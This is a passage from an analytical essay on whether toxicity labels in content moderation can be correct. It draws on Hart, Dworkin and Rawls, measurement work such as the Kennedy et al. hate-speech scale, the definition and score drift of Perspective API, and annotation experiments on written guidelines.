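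A label in a dataset is a record of a post's status, separate from the status itself, and it can be wrong in the way that a bank statement can be wrong about a balance. The philosopher Barry Smith made a similar distinction in an exchange with Searle, when he objected to the idea that a blip on a bank's computer disk counts as money. He argued that the blip only represents money and that nobody can buy anything with it. Searle later accepted the distinction.

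### Clear cases and doubtful ones

A moderator can't use Searle's formula to decide whether a particular post meets the terms of a rule. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart studied that problem in law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words need a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with them, but they also have a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Hart argued that somebody has to decide these cases because facts do not come already labeled.

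The generalisations policy has a core and a penumbra too. A stranger's post that Ruritanians are all lazy and dishonest is in the core. "The Ruritanian government is dishonest" is clearly outside the rule because it is about a government. "Ruritanians can't drive" is in the penumbra. It is a generalisation about a nationality, but one could reasonably call it either demeaning or a harmless joke.

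A longer policy would not remove the penumbra. Hart gave two reasons in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). People who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars, but they never weighed quiet against a child's electric toy car. Those who wrote the generalisations policy may never have considered a Ruritanian comedian who mocks her compatriots. Extra guidance for hard cases, like the Bluesky team's codebook, helps with the cases its writers thought of, but it also consists of general words that need interpreting.

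According to Hart, a person who applies a rule in the penumbra has to choose. The choice should be defensible and should rest on whether the new case resembles the clear ones closely enough in the respects that matter. Hart made the same argument in an unpublished essay from 1956. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* describes his view of discretion as a reasoned and constrained form of decision, between arbitrary choice and the mechanical application of a rule.

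The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart had oversimplified even the core. Fuller imagined a working truck that people want to set up in the park as a war memorial. It is a vehicle by any definition, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller meant the example to show that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without understanding its purpose.

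The charity that quotes the Ruritanian post is a case like Fuller's truck. Its post contains a demeaning generalisation, word for word, but removing it would do nothing to protect Ruritanians from contempt. Fuller's argument still leaves plenty of clear cases, such as the stranger's post, which violates both the policy's wording and any plausible purpose behind it. But matching words to a rule is not enough, because the correct label can depend on who is posting and why.

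### Do hard cases have right answers?

Hart's most prominent critic, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, denied that judges run out of law as often as Hart supposed. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tim later claims that this made it sacrilegious. The public is divided, and hardly any of the legislators had thought about Sundays. Dworkin argued that there may still be a right answer about whether the contract is valid. Nobody knows for certain whether Richard III murdered the princes, but that doesn't mean there is no answer.

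Dworkin considered two ways of denying this. The first is to say that "valid" and "invalid" leave room for a third category, as "young" and "old" leave room for "middle-aged". He agreed that a legal system could create such a category, but pointed out that lawyers treat "not valid" as the opposite of "valid". A judge has a duty to enforce a valid contract and not to enforce an invalid one. The second is to say that there is no third category, but that sometimes neither answer is true. People often support this by arguing that a legal claim cannot be true if reasonable lawyers who know all the facts still disagree about it. Dworkin replied that this argument assumes the only facts are physical facts and facts about how people think and behave. If slavery is unjust whatever anyone thinks, for example, a claim can be true even though nobody can prove it to everyone.

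Dworkin described a game to show what could make an answer right. In it, scholars discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may call a statement true only if Dickens wrote it or could not have denied it without contradicting himself. It is then true that David went to Salem House, but the question of whether he had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth has no answer. Under looser rules, a statement is true if it fits what Dickens wrote better than its opposite does and helps to explain the text. Nearly every interesting question then has an answer, even though the text is the same. Dworkin thought that if law works like the looser game, questions without a right answer will be rare in a mature legal system.

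A moderator who followed Dworkin and found the word "demeaning" vague would ask which decision about "Ruritanians can't drive" fits best with the rest of the policy, its stated aims and past decisions. If the platform had consistently left up jokes about other nationalities' cooking, that would be a good reason to leave this one up. Some posts that look debatable to an annotator with a one-line definition would turn out to have a right answer.

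How often this works depends on how much material there is to interpret. A judge has statutes and a long record of published cases, whereas Bluesky's public definition of intolerance is only five words long, so two answers may fit it equally well. A platform can also adopt stricter rules for how its policy is read. The threats-only policy ends with "Everything else is allowed", so it permits insults without mentioning them, though this doesn't settle whether "You'll regret this" is a threat. Hart was not persuaded that hard cases always have answers. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* notes that his postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994, still emphasised the law's indeterminacy. Moderation policies are newer and less detailed than most bodies of law, so Hart's view seems closer to the truth for them, even if Dworkin is right about courts.

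### Does a sound process find the right label or create it?

Developers often defend their labels by describing how carefully they produced them. For instance, two annotators might label each post and a third settle their disagreements. Whether such a process makes a label right depends on what the process is for. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three relations between a procedure and a just outcome.

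- In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to meet it. If two people want equal shares of a cake, one can cut it and take the piece that the other leaves.
- In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a fair trial can convict an innocent person.
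- In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. If people willingly make fair bets, then any distribution of winnings is fair, provided that they really did follow the rules.

A rule that comments must have at least 20 characters allows a nearly perfect procedure, because a program can count the characters. Labelling under the generalisations policy is usually more like a trial, where a careful process can still reach the wrong answer. The policy covers the stranger's post whether or not the annotators notice. Care makes errors less likely, but three careful people could still all misread the post and agree on the wrong label.

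By contrast, "Ruritanians can't drive" may have no correct label. If the policy, its purpose and past decisions support both answers equally well, the annotators have no correct answer to discover, and the third annotator's vote creates the label that the dataset will use. This still differs from gambling, where any result is fair, because the third annotator may decide whether the post is a violation but may not label it a threat of violence. So the process mostly finds labels in the core and creates some in the penumbra, within limits that the policy sets. Dworkin would say that labelling is like a trial even in the penumbra, because one answer nearly always fits better.

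### The policy-judgement view

These arguments make it possible to state precisely the view that a label is a judgement under a policy:

*A label is correct for a piece of content, in its context and under a policy version, if and only if a reasonable reading of that version supports it.*

Whether a label is true depends on the post's context, because a charity and a stranger can post the same words and deserve different labels. It also depends on the version of the policy, because policies change. An annotator who reads the policy reasonably takes account of its wording, its purpose and earlier decisions under it, and does not substitute the policy they would prefer.

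Under this definition, a label is correct if at least one reasonable reading supports it. If every reasonable reading makes the post a violation, only "violates" is correct, and if none does, only "does not violate" is correct. If reasonable readings differ, both labels are correct.

When reasonable readings of a policy support opposite labels for the same post, "correct" cannot mean "true", because "This post violates the policy" and "This post does not violate the policy" contradict each other. Both labels can still be permissible, in the way that two different chess moves can both be legal. When all reasonable readings agree, the label is correct in the stronger sense that the statement it stands for is true. When they differ, a follower of Hart would say that the policy leaves the matter open until someone with authority decides. A follower of Dworkin would replace "a reasonable reading"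 with "the best reading", and would then almost always get a single answer. The "reasonable reading" standard is easier to use, because people can often agree that a reading is reasonable without agreeing that it is the best, but it allows some labels that a better argument would have ruled out.

A label can also be correct without the decision behind it being defensible, because a defensible decision needs reasons that other people can check. An annotator who clicks "violates" on the stranger's post without reading it has labelled it correctly by luck.

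This view changes the question from whether a post is toxic to whether it breaks a rule. It explains what makes a policy label correct but leaves the everyday word "toxic" as disputed as it was. A platform cannot settle the dispute by copying the word into its rules. If a policy read only "Do not post toxic comments", many of the meanings that Kumar's participants had in mind would be reasonable readings of it, and a large share of disputed posts would have two correct labels.

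### Chosen rules and arbitrary labels

A platform's choice of rules can settle which labels are correct afterwards, so the labels need not be arbitrary just because the platform could have chosen other rules. Hart observed that it doesn't matter which side of the road the law tells people to drive on, but it matters a great deal that one side is clearly right and the other wrong. A driver on the left in France is on the wrong side, even though France could have chosen the left. Similarly, Dworkin noted that tennis authorities could change the rules so that a serve on the line was out. An umpire who calls that serve out under the present rules has still made a mistake.

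The argument also conflates two meanings of "arbitrary". A rule can be arbitrary in that another rule was possible, or in that there was no reason for choosing it. A rule about which side of the road to drive on may be arbitrary in both senses. A ban on demeaning generalisations is arbitrary only in the first, since there were presumably reasons for it, such as protecting people from contempt. Those reasons may be bad, and whether a policy itself can be wrong is a separate question. But someone who thinks the policy is a mistake can still label posts correctly under it.

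### Final rulings and correct ones

Someone has to make the final decision on a disputed post, whether that is a third annotator, a panel of experts or an appeals team, but that decision can still be wrong. Hart used the example of a game to show how a final ruling can be mistaken. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. If the scorer records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, the run stands, but it is still a mistake, because the scoring rule has not changed and the scorer's duty is to apply it.

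Hart compares cricket with an imaginary game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game the scorer cannot be wrong, and a player who announces the score can only be predicting what the scorer will say. In cricket, a player who announces the score is applying the same rule as the scorer, and may apply it better.

Under a written moderation policy, as in cricket, a ruling can be final and still be wrong. If final rulings were correct by definition, an appeals team could never discover that it had upheld a removal by mistake. A final ruling does create one new fact, that the platform ruled against the post. A dataset of past removals can therefore be accurate about the rulings and still be wrong about which posts violated the policy. A classifier trained on such data learns to predict what moderators do, including their regular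 mistakes, so its developers have in effect treated the rulings as correct by definition.

Hart accepted, however, that if a scorer ignored the scoring rule often enough and the players went along with it, they would no longer be playing cricket. Platforms face a greater risk of this than cricket clubs because the same company writes the rules, makes the final rulings, and may keep its detailed guidance private. If a platform leaves up most demeaning generalisations, an outsider may be unable to tell whether its moderators are making mistakes or following an unpublished exception.

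### Judgements and facts

Labelling depends on facts as well as judgement, so the last inference, that judgement rules out facts, is wrong. An annotator has to judge whether the stranger's post demeans people by calling them lazy and dishonest. But suppose "Ruritanians" is the nickname of a football club's supporters, and the post is about them. The correct label is then "does not violate", because the post is not about a nationality, even though the policy and everyone's values are unchanged. The correct label could also change if the author was quoting someone else, or if the policy came into force a day after the post. An annotator who is wrong about such facts may well choose the wrong label, however sincere the judgement. Courts likewise use judgement to decide whether a driver took reasonable care, but they also need to know how fast the car was going.

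It is therefore too strong to call a correct label a defensible policy judgement "rather than an observable fact". The judgement depends on observable facts about the post, its context and the policy's text, and in clear cases it is a fact that the post violates a given version of the policy. Searle insists that he can literally see a man score a touchdown because he knows the rules, and a moderator who knows the policy can likewise see that the stranger's post violates it. Applying a rule about comment length takes hardly any judgement. But nobody can determine the label from the text alone, without knowing which policy applies. In borderline cases, even someone who knows the policy and all the facts may have to choose between two reasonable readings.

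## Can toxicity be measured as a property of text?

Someone who believes that toxicity is a property of text can accept that no policy label follows from the text alone. A school that cancels sports day in hot weather chooses the temperature limit but measures the temperature with a thermometer. Similarly, two platforms could agree on a toxicity score for the Ruritanian post and still set different thresholds for removing posts.

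On this view, it doesn't matter much that people use "toxic" loosely, since they use "hot" loosely too. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) imagine a weather forecast that gives a 55% chance of "hot" and a 45% chance of "cold". It sounds absurd, but hate-speech classifiers usually report their results in much the same way. The team wanted to measure hate speech on a scale more like degrees of temperature.

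### How social scientists measure contested ideas

Social scientists measure many things that people define differently, such as depression and political incivility. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) describes the usual steps. Researchers first turn a broad and often disputed concept into a construct, an explicitly defined version that they can measure. They then build an instrument, such as a questionnaire, instructions for annotators or a classifier. Finally, they test construct validity, which is whether the instrument measures the construct.

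Suppose a researcher defines toxicity as contempt for people because of their nationality, ethnicity or religion. Swearing at a referee is then not toxic, however nasty it is. As an instrument, the researcher asks annotators to rate the contempt in each comment from 1 to 5. The tests that Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend for measures of social concepts would apply as follows:

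- Known groups: comments that experts already agree are contemptuous should score high, and harmless ones should score low.
- Convergent validity: the scores should rise and fall with other measures of contempt.
- Discriminant validity: the scores should not depend on things outside the definition, such as the writer's dialect or the length of the comment.
- Criterion validity: the scores should predict whatever contempt is supposed to lead to, such as complaints from the people it targets.

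Li and colleagues argue that researchers too often take a number that is easy to compute and name it after the concept they want to study. They note that critics have made the same complaint about "toxicity".

### A scale for hate speech

Kennedy and colleagues started with eight levels of speech, from calls for genocide, through neutral comments, to support for a group and counterspeech (arguing back against hate). They based their list of protected groups on US hate-crime law. They collected 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. About 10,000 US crowd workers answered ten questions about the comments they were shown. The survey underlined known slurs and named the group each might target, so that fewer people would miss an insult because they didn't know the word.

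The questions differ in difficulty, as exam questions do. Only strong students do well on a hard exam question, and only very hateful comments get the more hateful answers to a hard question in this survey. The team estimated these difficulties:

| What the question is about | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | −2.62 |
| Disrespect for the group | −2.26 |
| Attacking or defending the group | −1.10 |
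| Insulting the group | −0.94 |
| Calling the group inferior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanising the group | 0.61 |
| Humiliating the group | 0.63 |
| Whether the comment is hate speech | 0.86 |
| Calling for violence against the group | 2.22 |
| Calling for the killing of many of its members | 3.11 |

A plain average of the answers would be unfair to a comment that happened to get four strict annotators. The team therefore used a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, in a version that allows for differences between the people doing the marking:

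log(*P*ₖ ÷ *P*ₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that annotator *j* gives comment *n* answer *k* to question *i*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next less hateful answer. The other terms are:

- θₙ, the hatefulness of the comment, which is what the team wants to know
- δᵢ, the difficulty of the question
- αⱼ, the annotator's "severity"
- τₖ, the difficulty of moving up to answer *k* from the answer below it

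"Severity" is a confusing name here. A severe examiner is reluctant to give high marks, and in this survey a higher mark means more hateful. An annotator with a high α is therefore reluctant to choose the more hateful answers, and most people would call that annotator lenient.

If the Ruritanian post has a θ of 1.0, it falls between two of the team's example comments, a sneer about Arabs at 0.90 and an abusive demand that an immigrant learn the language at 1.18. An annotator with an α of 0 has to choose between "agree" and "neither disagree nor agree" when asked whether the post is insulting. If τ is 0 for that step, the right-hand side is 1.0 + 0.94 = 1.94, so the odds of "agree" are about 7 to 1. For an annotator with an α of 2, they are roughly even. If the question is instead whether the post calls for violence, the first annotator's odds drop to about 0.3 to 1.

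The two annotators may well give different answers, but the model can still assign the post a single value of θ. When one annotator answers the same question about two comments, δ, α and τ are the same both times, so the difference in log odds equals the difference between the comments' θ values, however lenient the annotator is.

To estimate α, the team had to distinguish lenient annotators from those who happened to get mild comments. Four people therefore rated each ordinary comment, and every annotator also rated six comments from a shared reference set. Kennedy and colleagues argue that this makes kappa much less important, because strict and lenient annotators should disagree with each other as long as each is consistent.

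The estimated difficulties followed the order the team had predicted, and the scale's reliability was 0.94 out of a possible 1. In the reference set, average scores rose with each level of hate speech, though the scale barely separated hostility from dehumanisation, or violence from genocide.

The scale also measured how hateful a comment was, which counting opinions cannot do. Agreement on whether a comment was hate speech explained only 36% of the variation in scores. Unanimity is a poor guide to how hateful a comment is, because everyone may agree that it is slightly hateful.

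### What the model assumes

The model places every comment, question and annotator on a single scale. This assumes that a more hateful comment is more likely to get a more hateful answer to every question, and that the questions have the same order of difficulty for every comment. A calm, courteous argument for killing a minority would break this assumption if annotators found it less insulting but more violent than a crude joke.

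Each annotator also gets only one α, which can't describe someone who is strict about racism and relaxed about sexism. Kennedy and colleagues point out that standard statistical tests can detect such patterns, but left most of that work for later.

Ignorance that annotators share is harder to correct. If they missed the "lynching tree" reference, adjusting for their general strictness would not recover it. Underlining slurs helps with this, but only for words the researchers already know.

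The good fit also depends partly on who remained in the data. The team removed 3,524 of the 11,143 annotators, or 31.6%. Some had skipped questions or appeared to be outside the United States, and others had rarely noticed that a comment mentioned a group. The team also removed people whose answers were too erratic or too predictable for the model, and people with extreme values of α. Dropping people because their answers don't fit the model makes the fit look better than it would with everyone included, although it makes sense to drop careless workers.

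Even so, the scale probably orders comments by hatefulness, as US crowd workers understand it, much better than a yes-or-no question would. Its makers expect that even other English-speaking countries will need a broader version of the theory behind it.

### One scale and two policies

According to Kennedy and colleagues, one advantage of a continuous scale is that people with different policies can set different thresholds. A strict platform might remove comments that score above 0.5 and a permissive one only those above 2.5, without new labels.

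This works if the two policies differ only in how much hatefulness they allow, but the generalisations policy and the threats-only policy also differ in another way. The threats-only policy prohibits writing "I'll break your legs" to a neighbour. That comment isn't about a protected group, so the survey would skip most of its questions and couldn't place the comment properly on the scale. A comment comparing Ruritanians to cockroaches would score high, but the threats-only policy would allow it. No threshold on the hate-speech scale could therefore reproduce that policy's labels.

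A researcher could build a separate scale for threats, but someone would first have to decide that threats are what matters, and the hate-speech scale provides no basis for that decision.

### How Perspective API defined toxicity

For years, the standard toxicity score in research came from Perspective API, which returned a score between 0 and 1 for a piece of text. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers measured toxicity in online discussion in 50 of them, tested language models in 61, and removed text flagged as toxic from training data in 29.

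Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace Jigsaw's project to a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The developers concluded that abuse silences people and makes them give up on conversations. They cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Jigsaw therefore defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion.

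Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxicity makes people leave. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed toxic content from people's social media feeds, and those people then spent less time on the sites. In other studies, hostility towards political opponents was the strongest predictor of shares, and toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger and deeper than others. They conclude that the same comment can repel some readers and attract others, so defining toxicity by whether it makes people leave treats an effect that varies between readers as a property of the text.

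This is persuasive, although the studies don't show that toxic comments never drive anyone away. An insult may drive its target out of a discussion while a hundred other people stay to argue, increasing total activity. Jigsaw's definition doesn't specify whose departure counts, but a response-dependent definition has to specify whose responses count.

The labels also didn't match the public definition. According to Hartmann and colleagues, that definition requires a comment to meet two criteria, but annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either one. Suppose that, of 100 comments, 30 are rude and 20 are likely to make people leave, with 10 counted in both groups. Only those 10 are toxic under the public definition, but annotators could label 40 as toxic. If they did, a classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would be wrong about 30 of the 40 comments it flagged, judged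 by the definition its users had read.

### What the score left out

Perspective scored each text without information about who wrote it, whom it was about or what came before it, so a charity and a stranger who posted the same ten words about Ruritanians would get the same score. Hartmann and colleagues report that the service often flagged reclaimed slurs and classified replies to hate as hateful. It also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the documentation didn't mention.

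Other errors are failures of discriminant validity. In Jigsaw's early tests of Perspective, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw disclosed the identity problem itself and ran a public competition to fix it. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this openness makes Perspective's failures unusually visible, so criticism of Perspective doesn't prove that it was worse than its more secretive competitors.

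The score itself was hard to interpret because Jigsaw adjusted it on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 had meant a 90% chance of toxicity there, the chance would have been much lower on an ordinary site, where toxic comments are rarer. In the evenly split dataset, a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. If only 2.7% of comments are toxic, the same rate as unsafe posts in the random Bluesky sample, the odds fall to 9 × 0.027 ÷ 0.973, or about 0.25 to 1, which is a chance of about 20%.

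### Same texts, different scores

Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time, often without telling users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the service.

Pozzobon and colleagues first rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Researchers give a language model the first part of a sentence, called the prompt, and score what the model writes next. In 2020, 21,744 prompts had toxicity scores above 0.5. In February 2023, 11,676 did. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% fall, but their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. The collection originally included 25,000 full sentences chosen for scores of at least 0.75, but only 5,228 sentences still scored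 that high.

In a separate test in April 2023, the team rescored text that 37 language models had produced for HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for only about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. An older OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place when its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Other models fell in rank although their own results barely changed or stayed the same. The least toxic models mostly kept their places.

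The texts had not changed, so if toxicity is a property of the text, at least one set of scores must have been wrong about some 10,000 prompts. Jigsaw had probably changed the scoring model, perhaps for the better, and researchers who compared old scores with new ones mistook that change for a difference between language models. Changes in the meaning of words since 2020 are unlikely to have made nearly half of the toxic prompts harmless in under three years, though Hartmann and colleagues accept that new slurs and coded language are good reasons to retrain a model. If every score had carried a version number, researchers could have seen that the scoring model was different.

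Perspective's central role also made its errors harder to notice. Researchers trained models on data labelled with Perspective scores, then used Perspective to evaluate them, so a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would still do well. Hartmann and colleagues add that even agreement with human labels often proved little, because many of those labels came from the annotation scheme that Jigsaw had used for its own training data.

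### The end of Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026 and isn't offering direct help with moving to another service. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. As of early December 2026, the plan appears unchanged.

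After the closure, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to repeat a Perspective measurement. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study how the service behaved. They have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines. Without these, outsiders can see, for example, that scores differed between dialects, but can't tell whether the annotators, their instructions or the texts they read caused the difference.

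### What is left of the measurement view

Perspective's failures don't prove that toxicity can't be measured. Another team could write a clearer definition, give it to both annotators and users, and announce every new version. Kennedy and colleagues had already shown a more careful approach. When they compared several classifiers' predictions with their own scale, Perspective's toxicity score correlated with it at 0.66 and their best model at about 0.84. The comparison favours their model because they had trained it on that scale, whereas Jigsaw had built Perspective to measure something else. Jigsaw also helped fund Kennedy and colleagues' project.

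Measuring toxicity requires context, since the charity and the stranger can post the same words. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor tool to consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation. Such a tool would measure a property of a post in its setting, and a careful observer could still get that property right or wrong.

A more radical objection is that "toxic" doesn't name a quantity. *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a study in which Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie interviewed volunteer moderators of Facebook groups. The moderators had no consistent meaning for the word and could apply it to an exchange, a person or a whole group. One moderator, from Mexico, associated it mainly with masculinity, and another knew it only from talk about romantic relationships. The researchers argue that the word is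 a metaphor and that it makes subjective decisions look like diagnoses.

A loosely used word can still lead to a sound measurement, because a construct is meant to replace the everyday word with something more exact. But "toxic" could be replaced by several different constructs. One team might measure contempt for groups, and another might measure how likely a comment is to make its target leave. Both measures could pass every validity test. If Ruritanians are used to such insults and ignore them, the Ruritanian post might correctly score high on the first measure and low on the second.

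Validity tests can't settle which of two competing measures really measures toxicity, because they take the definition as given. Physicists have a theory of heat that explains why different kinds of thermometer should agree and helps to show which one is wrong when they don't. Nobody has a comparable theory of toxicity. The word may cover several properties that researchers could each measure well, but a platform would still have to decide which of them it cares about and how much of each to allow.

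Some newer models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, take the definition of toxicity as a written instruction each time they assess a text. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, this leaves the choice of definition to whoever writes the instruction.

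## How does a written policy give a label a right answer?

Once a platform has decided what to prohibit, it has to write a policy that people who had no part in the decision, or a program, can apply. The policy-judgement view assumes that a written policy can guide them well enough for labels to be right or wrong. If people who had read the same policy disagreed about posts as much as people who had read none, it would make little sense to ask which label the policy supports. Researchers have tested the assumption on human annotators and, more recently, on language models.

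### Opinions and rulings

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view set out in written guidelines. A researcher studying how people feel about the Ruritanian post needs descriptive labels, while an engineer whose classifier has to enforce the generalisations policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues argue that most language datasets had not aimed at either, so their labels neither recorded the range of people's views nor reflected one view consistently.

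If two annotators give their own opinions of the Ruritanian post and disagree, they may hold different views or one of them may have made a mistake, and there is no standard to check them against. If they were applying written guidelines, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. The team can then correct the annotator who made the mistake or rewrite the unclear guidelines.

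To see how much difference guidelines make, the team randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

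| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Two annotators picked at random from the opinion group disagreed about 26% of the posts, compared with 6% in the group with detailed guidelines. The more formal question can't explain the improvement, because the third group answered it too, with only a short definition, and disagreed as much as the opinion group. Those two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. People with the short definition were probably filling its gaps with their own opinions, and annotators given Bluesky's five-word definition of intolerance would presumably do much the same.

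Large platforms use far longer guidelines. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021.

### Agreement on a view that may be wrong

The experiment shows that people can put their own opinions aside and apply someone else's view fairly consistently, at least to 200 posts from one collection. It doesn't show that the view is right. If one group labelled posts under the generalisations policy and another under the threats-only policy, both with detailed guidelines, each group could reach a kappa of 0.78 even though the two gave the Ruritanian post opposite labels.

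Somebody therefore has to decide which view the guidelines will contain. Röttger and colleagues warn that this decision can disregard the views of minorities if they have no part in it. But written guidelines at least let outsiders read the chosen view and object to it. When developers take a majority vote among annotators who had no guidelines, the labels also favour some views, but nobody has written down which ones.

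Even detailed guidelines leave gaps, and Röttger and colleagues accept that annotators will always have to use personal judgement for some posts. The remaining 6% of disagreement in the second group could come from carelessness or from posts in what Hart called the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule applies. These causes have different remedies, but they can't be told apart from the agreement figures.

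### Features and violations

Turning a policy into a checklist can reduce the need for judgement. Under the generalisations policy, annotators could say whether a post is about a nationality, ethnicity or religion, whether it generalises, and whether it is demeaning. A program could then record a violation whenever all three answers were yes.

Bluesky's software treats images similarly. According to Majumdar and colleagues, a commercial classifier from the company Hive scores each image for 128 kinds of content, and Bluesky's program compares some of the scores with fixed thresholds. A self-harm score of at least 0.96 triggers the "self-harm" label, and a sexual-activity score of at least 0.90 triggers "porn". The software never checks whether the image as a whole breaks the rule.

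Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people reach the same verdicts when they tick off features as when they judge violations. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each prohibited three features, and any one of them was enough for a violation. The comment guidelines, for example, prohibited threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion.

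For each code, the team chose 2,000 pictures or comments. In one condition, 20 people looked at each item without knowing about any rule and answered yes or no to whether it had each of the three features. The team counted a violation if a person answered yes to at least one. In another condition, 20 people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then said which features justified their decision. The 3,373 participants were all crowd workers in the United States or Canada.

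Balagopalan and colleagues call the first kind of label "descriptive" and the second "normative". They use "descriptive" more broadly than Röttger does. They apply it even to labels from his group with detailed guidelines, because those annotators decided whether posts met the criteria for hate speech, not whether the posts violated a content policy.

People who were asked about an item's features found more violations under all four codes than people who were asked whether it broke a rule. The two methods should give the same result if an item breaks a rule exactly when it has one of three features. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people were less likely to say that an item had the feature when they were judging whether it broke a rule.

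The team tested several explanations for the gap:

- Missing context: a further group answered the questions about features after learning, for instance, that the clothes were for an office or school. Their answers still differed from those of people judging violations.
- The order of the questions: it made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features.
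- Negative wording: asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference either.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, because a mistake could harm someone. Suppose an annotator is 60% sure that a comment is obscene. If she is asked only whether it is obscene, "yes" is more likely to be right. But if she is judging a violation and thinks a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a wrongful approval, she should answer "yes" only when she is more than two-thirds sure (2 ÷ (2 + 1)). She will therefore answer "no", even though she is still 60% sure that the comment is obscene. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

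### The trouble with checklists

The result suggests that people set the cut-off for words like "obscene" or "demeaning" partly by what will follow from the answer. An annotator who calls a remark demeaning in a survey may not think it demeaning enough to remove. That is a problem if annotators apply a policy by ticking off its criteria, because a checklist treats each criterion as a fact that one person can record and another can later use in a rule.

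Small shifts also add up when any one feature is enough for a violation. Suppose each of three features has a 20% chance of a "yes" when people are only describing a comment, and a 15% chance when they are judging it. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one "yes" is 49% when people describe the comment and 39% when they judge it.

Classifiers can learn the same harshness. The team trained some models on verdicts built from features and others on direct judgements of violation, then tested both on direct judgements. The models trained on feature-based verdicts were less accurate and produced more false positives. The loss of accuracy was comparable to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the training data.

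For content moderation, however, the evidence is weaker than the overall result suggests. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on only 3.5% of the comments, compared with 37.8% of the meals. With 20 answers per group for each item, the test could detect only large differences, but the average gap for comments was also small. The team had chosen items that arguably had at least one of the features, so the gap might be even smaller on ordinary posts. The participants weren't trained moderators, who might apply a checklist more strictly.

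Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgements as the correct ones, since the purpose of such a system is to reproduce people's decisions about violations. On the policy-judgement view, those judgements can still be wrong. If a rule prohibits obscene language and 20 lenient annotators let a plainly obscene comment pass, all 20 are wrong. Leniency is easier to defend in doubtful cases, where a reasonable reader might assume that the platform would rather leave a comment up than remove it by mistake. A platform can settle this by adding a rule on how to treat doubt, much as criminal courts have a standard of proof. With or without such a rule, developers who want labels that record violations should give annotators the policy and ask whether the post violates it.

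### Writing policies for a model to follow

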